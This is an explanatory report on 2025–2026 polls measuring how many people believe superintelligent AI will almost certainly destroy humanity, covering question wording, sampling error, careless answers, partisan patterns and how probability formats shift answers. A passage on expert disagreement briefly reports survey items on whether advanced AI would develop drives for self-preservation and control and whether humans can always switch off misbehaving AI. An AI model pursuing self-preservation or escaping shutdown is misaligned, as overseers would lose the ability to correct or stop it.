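# Public Belief That Superintelligent AI Will Almost Certainly Cause Catastrophe, and Its Effects on Behaviour

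## The belief and the chain from belief to behaviour

In a September 2026 poll, 17% of US adults said that artificial intelligence (AI) will almost certainly destroy humanity. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 people online for the news organisation Politico, and according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) the share was the same on the political right and left. If the figure is roughly right, tens of millions of Americans hold this belief. It is less clear exactly what they believe and whether it changes their behaviour.

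### What the belief claims

The belief is that superintelligent AI will almost certainly cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system, so the belief is a forecast. Philosophers call the risk of such a catastrophe an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not qualify, but a permanent loss of people's say over their future might, even if everyone survived.

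The belief also has an "if" in it that polls tend to drop. One can be nearly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and still doubt that anyone will manage to build it. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems,

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence is built),

where the upright bar reads "given that". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% given superintelligence, but sees only a 40% chance that a company builds such a system in her lifetime, arrives at 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. She shares the core of the belief and would still have no good reason to tick "almost certainly".

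Small changes in wording can shift the meaning just as much. The Blaze describes the 17% as people who think AI *will* almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes them as "almost certain" that it *could*, which is a much weaker claim. Also, not everyone has in mind a machine with its own aims. In Quinnipiac University's national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

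Researchers and their online followers informally call a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their *p(doom)*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. These estimates are hard to compare because people differ in the outcome they mean and the period they consider. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning*. He could give a much higher figure for the century without contradicting himself.

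Estimates would probably still differ widely even if everyone agreed on the outcome and the time span. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but superintelligence has no such record, and experts share no model for calculating the probability. Among the 111 AI experts whom Field surveyed, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced ones. When neither past frequencies nor an agreed model can establish an outcome's probability, the situation is called *deep uncertainty*. Any p(doom) is therefore a judgement, and near certainty of catastrophe is an unusually confident judgement.

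### Four attitudes that headlines run together

News reports often treat four attitudes as one: being worried about catastrophe, thinking it possible, thinking it likely, and being nearly certain of it. Worry is a feeling, and people can have it without estimating a probability. A father can worry throughout his daughter's flight even though he knows the plane will land safely. The other three attitudes are positions on a scale of probability, which one might put at above zero, above one half, and close to one. Anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe must also think it likely and possible, but someone who thinks it possible may not think it likely, and someone who thinks it likely may not be nearly certain.

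American polls from 2026 give some idea of how far apart these levels of belief are. Quinnipiac University found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 62% of voters said the technology could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The share who are nearly certain is lower still, at 17%. These pollsters questioned different samples in different months, so the falling figures do not track one group of people. Any of the four could be carelessly reported as the share of Americans who fear an AI apocalypse.

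Some poll answers are hard to classify because they don't show how likely respondents think catastrophe is. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. A respondent might mean that extinction is more likely than not, or that even a 10% chance is far too high when everyone's life is at stake.

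These differences in belief have large effects on behaviour. Someone who thinks extinction is possible has good reason to support precautions and to keep paying into a pension, while someone who is nearly certain of it and expects it soon may see little point in either.

### How the belief became public

The old fear that machines will turn on their makers reached a wide public as a warning from leading scientists in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement. They wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Field). The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in fifty could have signed it in good conscience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute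 in California, went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones, everyone on Earth will die.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. Hubinger publicly agreed and gave his figure of more than 10%, which EURweb attributes to him and not to the company. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading US companies to slow down together, and on 13 September Public First began its poll. None of these warnings described catastrophe as nearly certain. Coxon wrote "could", and a chance somewhat above 10% leaves survival more likely. Some of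 the 17% may have held the belief for years, some may have taken it from bleaker sources, and some may have taken "could" to mean "will", but a single poll cannot distinguish these groups.

### From a message to an action

Before a warning of this kind changes what a person does, five things usually have to happen. The person has to receive the warning, form some probability from it, sincerely hold the resulting belief, think of it when making a choice, and see some action as worthwhile. Take an imaginary 41-year-old bus mechanic, Dale, whose employer sends him a form every November to set how much of his pay goes into his retirement account. The question is whether warnings about AI will ever affect the amount he chooses.

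Dale may simply not have heard. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That is a lot for a technology story, but it still leaves out about three people in ten. Counts of reach can mislead. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, whereas EURweb reports 100 million views, and one person can account for several views.

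A person may hear about the risk from a colleague and still form no estimate of its probability. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that 15% of respondents in Politico's poll could not answer the question, perhaps for this reason. A person may also distrust the source of the warning. Landymore reports that 26% in the same poll considered the AI leaders' warnings a marketing stunt, and someone who thinks so has no reason to raise his estimate because of them.

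A pollster now reaches Dale, and he ticks "almost certainly". He may not believe it. He may dislike the companies and their leaders, and pick the harshest answer available to show it, which survey researchers call expressive responding. The motive is common enough. Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An insincere answer has no consequences for him, and it looks the same as a sincere one in the survey results.

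Even a sincere belief has to come to mind when a person is making a decision if it is to affect what they do. The best evidence on this point is Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% called extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely without naming AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people as long as they see no effect of AI in their own lives. Ranking political issues is a demanding test, and someone who doesn't think about AI at election time might still think about it when picturing their old age. Even so, the gap is too wide to assume that people who expect a catastrophe have it on their minds.

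Finally, suppose Dale does think of extinction while filling in the form. He still has to find something worth doing about it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a real truck driver from Minnesota, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Psychologists would say he lacks *efficacy*, the belief that an available action would reduce the threat and that one is able to take it. Saving less would not make Dale any safer. It would only let him spend money now that he doesn't expect to be alive to spend later, and if he is wrong he will be poor at 70, so he may well leave the amount on the form unchanged.

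Losses along such a chain compound quickly. If, to invent a figure, four in five people got past each of five links, only about a third would reach the end (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). We should therefore expect a weak effect on behaviour even if most of the public is sincere, and such an effect does not show that respondents were lying. The chain is a simplification. People also act on dread without having a probability in mind, and a woman who goes to a protest because her friends are going may pick up the belief there.

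### Correlation, causation and borrowed evidence

The protester's case shows why it is hard to learn from surveys how the belief affects behaviour. Surveys mostly yield correlations, which show that two things tend to occur together but not whether changing one would change the other. For example, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's survey of American fears, people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The reporter, David Brancaccio, wondered whether using AI builds trust or whether keen users are optimists by nature, and said he could not tell from the data. Worried people may also avoid AI.

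Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field infers that persuasion should begin with explaining the concepts, which would follow if knowledge produces concern. But concern also leads people to read about a subject, which could produce the same correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also come through a single AI safety fellowship, and people who apply for such a fellowship are presumably already worried.

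The same survey also included a better test, a randomised experiment. Survey software randomly assigned each expert one of four passages: three warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that doesn't mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Because assignment was random, researchers can attribute a larger shift among readers of a warning to the warning, provided the groups are big enough. But with 111 participants, the groups averaged fewer than thirty people each, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed had replied. The experiment also covers only the first step in the chain, from message to opinion.

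Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the rest of the chain. A short text will not make people nearly certain that they are going to die, and researchers should not induce that belief even if they find a way to. They can only compare people who already hold the belief with people who do not, and these groups also differ in other ways, most obviously in age. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times describes, adults under 30 were more concerned about AI than those over 60, and young people tend to have less saved and to change jobs more often whatever they think about AI. If a study found that believers had little saved, the reason might be their age rather than their belief.

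The belief is also new on this scale, and decisions about pensions or children take years to show up in any record, so researchers study people who expected other catastrophes. Members of some religious groups were nearly certain that the world would end on a particular day, and outsiders could observe what they did with their money and jobs before and after that date. Unlike believers in AI catastrophe, however, they usually expected to be rescued. Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison because the danger is human-made, potentially final and beyond any one person's control, and whole populations lived with it for decades. But people can fear nuclear war, or even think it likely, without being nearly certain that it will happen.

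Research on climate change bears on whether alarm moves people to act or to give up, although climate harm is gradual and is usually forecast to fall well short of extinction. Pandemics provide rarer evidence, because they left records of what frightened people did as well as what they told pollsters. These records show whether people stayed at home and followed the rules. But people who stayed at home lowered their own risk that same week. People who fear superintelligence have no similar way to protect themselves, so the pandemic record probably overstates how much an equal fear of AI would change their behaviour.

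## How many people hold the belief

The 17% figure comes from one question in one online poll, which Public First ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Other pollsters who asked Americans about AI and human survival that autumn got figures as high as 73%. Opinion has shifted since 2023, but figures that year already ranged from 4% to 61%, so much of the variation must come from differences in the questions.

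### The Politico poll in full

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of US adults called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A further 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. The remaining 15% gave none of these answers. Headlines saying that two thirds of Americans fear destruction by AI combine the top three groups (63%), so they count people who see a moderate risk alongside those who answered "almost certain".

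Four of the answers describe the size of a risk and the top one describes a near certainty, so no answer fits someone who thinks catastrophe is likely but far from certain. A respondent who puts the chance at 70% has to choose between "significant", which sounds too mild, and "almost certain", which overstates their view. Some of the 17% who chose "almost certain" were probably less sure than that answer implies.

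The news reports paraphrase the question without printing it, and they leave its time span vague. The Express Tribune describes AI "eventually" destroying humanity, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that AI "could destroy humanity one day".

The poll's stated margin of error, 2.2 points either way, matches the standard formula for a random sample of 2,064 people and an answer near 50% (1.96 × √(0.25/2,064) ≈ 0.022). For an answer that 17% of people choose, the same formula gives about 1.6 points, which would put the true share between roughly 15% and 19%. But the formula covers only chance variation from random sampling. It doesn't account for people who misread the question or click without reading, or for differences between people who answer online surveys and people who never do.

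Public First also polled outside the United States. 72news.ru reports that the poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries, or about 2,070 in each. It says that 50.8% of people in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the US and 45.1% in Germany see risks of this kind, and it describes Spain as the least fearful, with 39.8% in favour of further development. The American figure matches the 48% of Americans who wanted development paused. It can't measure perceived risk, because 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. The site was relaying a report by the news agency TASS, and someone has very probably mistaken support for a pause for fear of destruction. If so, these figures don't measure how many Britons or Germans are nearly certain of catastrophe.

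### Why the same public gives both 4% and 73%

The highest figure, 73%, measures concern. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the risk at 2% can answer "very concerned" without exaggerating, because everyone's life is at stake. According to The Straits Times, a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month also found 73% worried, but their worry was that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, which need not mean extinction.

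Other polls from the same weeks measure this belief even less directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but this could include harm far short of human extinction. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times covers, 64% said that AI is developing too fast, 27% that the pace is about right and 8% that it is too slow. Someone could choose "too fast" only because they fear losing their job.

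Pollsters who ask about likelihood get lower figures, though not consistently. The technology site Android Central reports that 53% of Americans in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. In Jain's poll the following summer, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. A real drop of that size seems unlikely, because the news worsened in the months between the polls.

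Other answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll suggest that 53% is too high an estimate of how many people believe AI will probably destroy humanity. In the poll, 63% thought it likely that AI will become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass humans. If everyone answered both items, at least 24% agreed with both (63 + 61 − 100), though it is hard to see how both could come true. Another item found that 60% thought it likely that AI will help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% expected AI both to do that and to destroy humanity. AI could do the first and later the second, but a simpler explanation is that many people choose "somewhat likely" when a statement sounds plausible as they read it.

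Agree-or-disagree statements have a similar weakness, because some respondents agree with most of what an interviewer puts to them. In May 2023, Business Insider reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of American adults said that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, nearly three times as many as disagreed. Respondents could not say how likely they thought the threat was, so some who agreed may have considered it remote.

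Naming AI in the question also seems to raise reported concern. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. In September, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI doing so. Because AI is a technology, the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern. The groups are not quite the same, and alarming news over the summer may have raised concern between the polls. Even so, the wording probably accounts for part of the difference, because a named danger is easier to picture than an unnamed one.

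The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asks people to name three possible causes of human extinction without suggesting any. In December 2022, 7% included AI, and in a later survey 24% did. Anyone nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity should think of it when asked for three causes, so the later result is consistent with a near-certain group of 17%, but the earlier one is too low.

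Few US adults think AI is the most likely cause of human extinction. In a 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 4% chose it. That same year, YouGov found that 46% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, which placed AI fifth among nine possible causes. These results are compatible because people can be seriously worried about AI and still think something else is more likely to kill everyone.

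The 4% is also an upper limit on how many American adults could consistently have held the belief in 2023, because anyone nearly certain that AI will wipe out humanity must also consider it the most likely cause of extinction. Either the belief has spread at least fourfold in three years, or many of the 17% did not literally mean "almost certain", or both. The limit is only approximate, because people are not always consistent and "destroy humanity" can cover outcomes short of extinction, but it is a good reason to doubt that the full 17% hold the belief.

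Differences in time span also make polls hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50, but many pollsters set no limit. Someone who believes that AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year should put the risk at about 10% within ten years, 63% within a century and 95% within three centuries (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If asked whether this will happen "one day", that person could honestly answer "almost certain" and still have good reason to save for retirement.

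Smaller changes in wording may matter much less. After its first poll in 2023, YouGov worried that it had pushed respondents towards alarm, because the question was worded as if AI could end humanity and followed another about a pause in AI research. YouGov repeated the poll without these features and got almost identical results, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned, and 10% who thought it impossible that AI could end humanity. These features are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 46% and 4% in the same year. The gap comes from asking about concern in one poll and about the single most likely cause in the other.

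Pollsters can also detect real changes in opinion by repeating a question in similar words. The share of respondents concerned in YouGov's polling had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, MarketingProfs reports, but YouGov found it rising again during 2025. The table compares the main questions.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Advanced AI destroying humanity, no date given | "Almost certain" | 17% | The Express Tribune |
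| Same poll | Same question | Moderate risk or higher | 63% | Common Dreams |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | "High risk" | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| CBS News, September 2026 | AI acting on its own to harm people | Worried | Most | CBS News |
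| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% | Jain |
| YouGov, early 2026 | "A technology" ending the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% | YouGov |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% | Android Central |
| YouGov, November–December 2024 | AI ending the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 36% | MarketingProfs |
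| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI as an existential threat to humanity | Agree | 61% | Business Insider |
| YouGov, 2023 | AI ending the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% | YouGov |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Most likely cause of human extinction | AI | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 and later | Three causes of extinction, in people's own words | AI among the three | 7%, later 24% | Existential Risk Observatory |

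### Volunteers and careless answers

Even a well-worded question gives a poor estimate if the people who answer it don't represent the population. Many online polls use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards, rather than being selected at random. The Express Tribune describes Public First's poll only as online, and nothing in the coverage suggests a random sample. Ipsos, by contrast, ran the ABC News/Washington Post survey on a *probability-based panel*, whose members it selects at random and invites to join.

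Pollsters correct opt-in samples by weighting. If a sample has too few young men, each young man's answers count for more. This works for the traits used in the weighting but can fail badly for others. Suppose heavy social media users make up 30% of the public but 60% of a panel, and 25% of them are nearly certain of catastrophe, compared with 10% of everyone else. The true share would be 14.5% (0.30 × 25 + 0.70 × 10), but the panel's share would be 19%. Weighting by age and sex would remove only the part of this error associated with age and sex. Nobody knows the size or direction of this error in the Politico poll, since panel members might equally be keener on technology than other people and less afraid of it.

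Some respondents also click through a survey without reading it, in order to finish. If 10% of a sample choose at random among six options, which is how many the Politico question had if "don't know" was one of them, each option receives about 1.7 points from people who expressed no view (10/6 ≈ 1.7). This matters most for rare answers. With a share *c* of careless respondents, *k* options and a true share *s* among those who pay attention, the pollster observes

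observed share = (1 − c) × s + c/k.

If 10% of respondents pick one of the six options at random, a true share of 2% is observed as 3.5% (0.9 × 2 + 1.7). A true share of 17% stays at 17%, because each option also gets about 17% of the random answers. Purely random clicking therefore can't explain the headline figure, but at that rate about 35 of the roughly 350 people in the sample who answered "almost certain" would have picked it by chance.

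Some careless respondents, however, choose the first option rather than clicking at random. If "almost certain" came first and all of the careless 10% chose it, the share among attentive respondents would be about 8% ((17 − 10)/0.9 ≈ 7.8). People who pick the most dramatic answer as a joke would have the same effect. Pollsters can guard against this by reversing the order of the answers for half the sample and by dropping anyone who fails a question with an obvious right answer. The reports on the Politico poll don't mention whether Public First did either.

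In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October, which used a random sample of 2,545 adults, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The top two answers in the Politico poll add up to 37%. The similar results offer some reassurance that Public First's panel isn't far more fearful than the country, though the questions differ and the polls were a month apart. The comparison can't show how the 37% divides between "significant" and "almost certain", and the 17% depends on that division. A range of 8% to 17% for the share who sincerely hold the near-certain belief fits this evidence better than a confident 17%, though the lower end rests on a guess about careless clicking.

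### Party differences

The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the Politico results by 2024 vote. Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters were equally likely to answer "almost certain", at 17% each. Harris's voters were more likely to see a significant risk (26% against 17%) and slightly more likely to see a moderate one (29% against 27%). The national figure for "almost certain" is also 17%, so the share among people who voted for neither candidate must be close to that too.

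The two groups of voters may look this similar partly by chance. If each group had about 700 people, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about four points, so one group could be somewhat more convinced than the other and the results might not show it. Careless answers also make groups look more alike, but they are a less likely explanation because they would have had the same effect on "significant risk", where the gap is nine points.

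In every 2026 poll of milder attitudes that found a large party gap, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. The Pulse of NH reports that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. CBS News, however, found that views on whether AI will harm people did not closely follow party or age.

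In 2023 Trump voters were the more worried group. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, conducted from 9 to 15 May that year. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2020, 70% thought that AI threatens humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The two polls used different questions, but YouGov's repeated question shows a similar shift. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

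Worry about AI has become more partisan. YouGov found that liberals have become more concerned, while conservatives are about as concerned as they were. Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax. This doesn't seem to have reduced his supporters' concern. It may have kept their concern from rising, but a comparison of two years can't settle that. As far as one poll can show, near certainty of catastrophe has not become more partisan.

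### Who the near-certain are

Little is known about the 17% beyond how they voted. The Blaze asked Politico for more information about the respondents but had no reply by its deadline. The Express Tribune reports that concern extended across gender and age groups, but that describes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, a group nearly four times as large as the 17%.

Polls on related questions suggest which groups may be more likely to hold the belief. Young people may be one, as 65% of adults under 30 told Ipsos that AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. People who feel well informed about AI may be another. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Heavy users of AI, however, worried less in Chapman University's survey. Working in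 the industry seems to make little difference. When YouGov asked about "a technology" in early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. Religion may also matter, since Evangelicals were among the most concerned groups in the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, although their worry could have had more to do with distrust of new technology than with superintelligence.

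But these findings are all about people who worry, and the party figures show that worry can be a poor guide to who is near-certain. The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on "high risk" would have wrongly suggested that the near-certain are mostly Democrats. Guesses about age may be wrong in the same way. Young adults could make up most of the 17% who answered "almost certain", or they could mostly have answered "significant" while some other group makes up most of the 17%.

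A sample of about 350 believers is too small to compare most subgroups reliably. If it were split into six equal age groups, each would have fewer than sixty people and a margin of error of about 13 points on any answer near 50%. A pollster would have to screen about 5,900 adults to interview 1,000 who say that catastrophe is almost certain. Public First may already have enough believers in its full sample of 12,407. If the share in the other five countries is similar to the American share, that sample includes about 2,100.

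## How question format changes the probability people give

Most people who answer a poll about AI and extinction have never worked out a probability for it, so they produce one on the spot, and their answer depends heavily on how the pollster asks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked members of the public in two formats how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other.

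### From a feeling to a number

Someone with no prior estimate has to interpret the question, recall whatever seems relevant, and match the resulting feeling to one of the answers offered, and can make a mistake at each step.

People misread even familiar probabilities. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and their colleagues asked people in several cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow, but a majority chose that meaning only in New York. People in the European cities preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". Someone who reads forecasts that way might think a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity means that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

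Forecasters may also misread "extinction". The institute counted a fall in the world's population to 5,000 as extinction, a loss of about 99.99994% of 8 billion people. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo guesses that many forecasters have losses of 99% to 99.99% in mind. A 99% loss would leave 80 million people alive.

People then search their memories, which hold more examples of some dangers than of others. CCSP (2008), a draft review for the US Climate Change Science Program, describes experiments from 1978 in which Lichtenstein and colleagues told well-educated Americans that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year in the United States, then asked them to estimate the deaths from other causes. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes roughly a hundredfold and underestimated deaths from common causes roughly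 tenfold. Psychologists attribute part of this pattern to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can remember an extinction caused by AI, so people draw on films, arguments they have heard and recent news.

Finally, respondents have to turn a feeling into a number. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalls it, she said she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." A 15% chance that everyone dies is enormous, even though 15 looks low on a scale from 0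 to 100.

Experts have this difficulty too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on oesophageal cancer marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable with so little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat.

### 2% or 1 in 30 million

The institute ran its public survey alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 912 respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to Williams. The institute recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When asked for percentages, they gave median answers of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

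The institute then went back to people from this sample with a new version of the question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The medians were now 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The two answers about AI differ by a factor of

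0.02 ÷ (1/30,000,000) = 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

For extinction from any cause, the factor is 750,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. A government could justify vast spending on prevention with the first figure and almost none with the second.

One possible cause is the odds format. In daily life, people mostly see percentages between about 5 and 95, in weather forecasts or election coverage, and hear "1 in a million" in talk about lotteries. To express 1 in 30 million as a percentage, a respondent would have to type 0.0000033%. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) found that people in a large Dutch survey almost never used decimals when they typed their own percentages. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is extremely unlikely but possible,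 and who answers in whole numbers, can go no lower than 1%, which is 300,000 times the median that people gave as odds.

The other possible cause is the list of rare events. Karger demonstrated its effect on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. She gave odds both times, so the example alone had raised her answer at least fourteenfold. One person's guess proves little, but the institute saw something similar in a further survey. When it removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents gave the lowest probability still on it. Karger says they may have a poor sense of scale, or may just mean that the risk is very low.

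Asking the same people again could also have lowered their answers, because someone who sees a repeated question, this time with a list of rare events, may conclude that their first answer was too high.

Some respondents may have got the odds backwards. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A frightened respondent who made this mistake would enter a very large X and be counted as seeing almost no danger. The coin and lightning examples should have helped prevent this mistake, and it seems unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

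The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results cover only two of the four combinations:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Median 2% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | Median 1 in 30 million |

To separate the effects of answer format and examples, a researcher would randomly assign new respondents to give odds or percentages, with or without examples, and ask each person only once. The examples would have to match the answer format, so people giving percentages would see the lightning example as about 0.0003%. Suppose that, compared with a median of 2% for percentages without examples, the median was 1 in 5,000 for odds without examples and 1 in 50,000 for percentages with examples. The format would then account for a factor of 100 and the examples for a factor of 1,000. Together they would account for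 a factor of 100,000, leaving a factor of six that could come from combining the two or from asking people repeatedly. A fifth group could see only common events as examples, to test whether people are learning how small probabilities work or just staying close to the numbers they see.

None of this would establish which answer is closer to the truth. A respondent learns nothing about superintelligence from knowing how often lightning kills people, although it may help them express a belief they already have. Karger suspects that examples improve estimates of rare events, because most people have no feel for the difference between 1% and 1 in a million. Researchers can test this for events with known frequencies, such as deaths from falling fridges. In 2024 he described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking had so far produced more accurate answers than others.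 Only a few hundred people had taken part, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. In another comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent suggests asking first for the order of magnitude (say, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then for a figure within it.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

People who have no idea how likely something is often answer 50%. When researchers asked people to think aloud while answering such questions, many used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty. In earlier work, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked people to explain their answers. Those who had said 50% were more likely than others to choose "no idea" or "no one can know the chances" over "a good estimate".

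A 2018 study tested whether changing how people enter a probability would reduce answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. It randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to one of three versions of a survey with eighteen probability questions, mostly about health. One group typed any number from 0 to 100, another clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and a third clicked on the same line and then refined the answer with a magnifier. In the group that typed, 31% of answers were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, compared with 5% in each of the other two groups.

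Much of that drop came from the way the software recorded clicks. It stored two decimal places, so a click meant for the middle might count as 50.21%. After rounding to whole numbers, the share was 32% for typed answers, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnifier. Answers of 50% fell by only four or five percentage points. The line therefore changed some people's answers, but others still answered 50%, either out of habit or because they really did see an even chance.

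A few people who answer 50% to mean "no idea" can badly distort an average. If one respondent in ten does this and the rest average 4%, the overall average is 8.6% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 4). A reporter could also wrongly write that one in ten people see at least an even chance of extinction. The median would barely move, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

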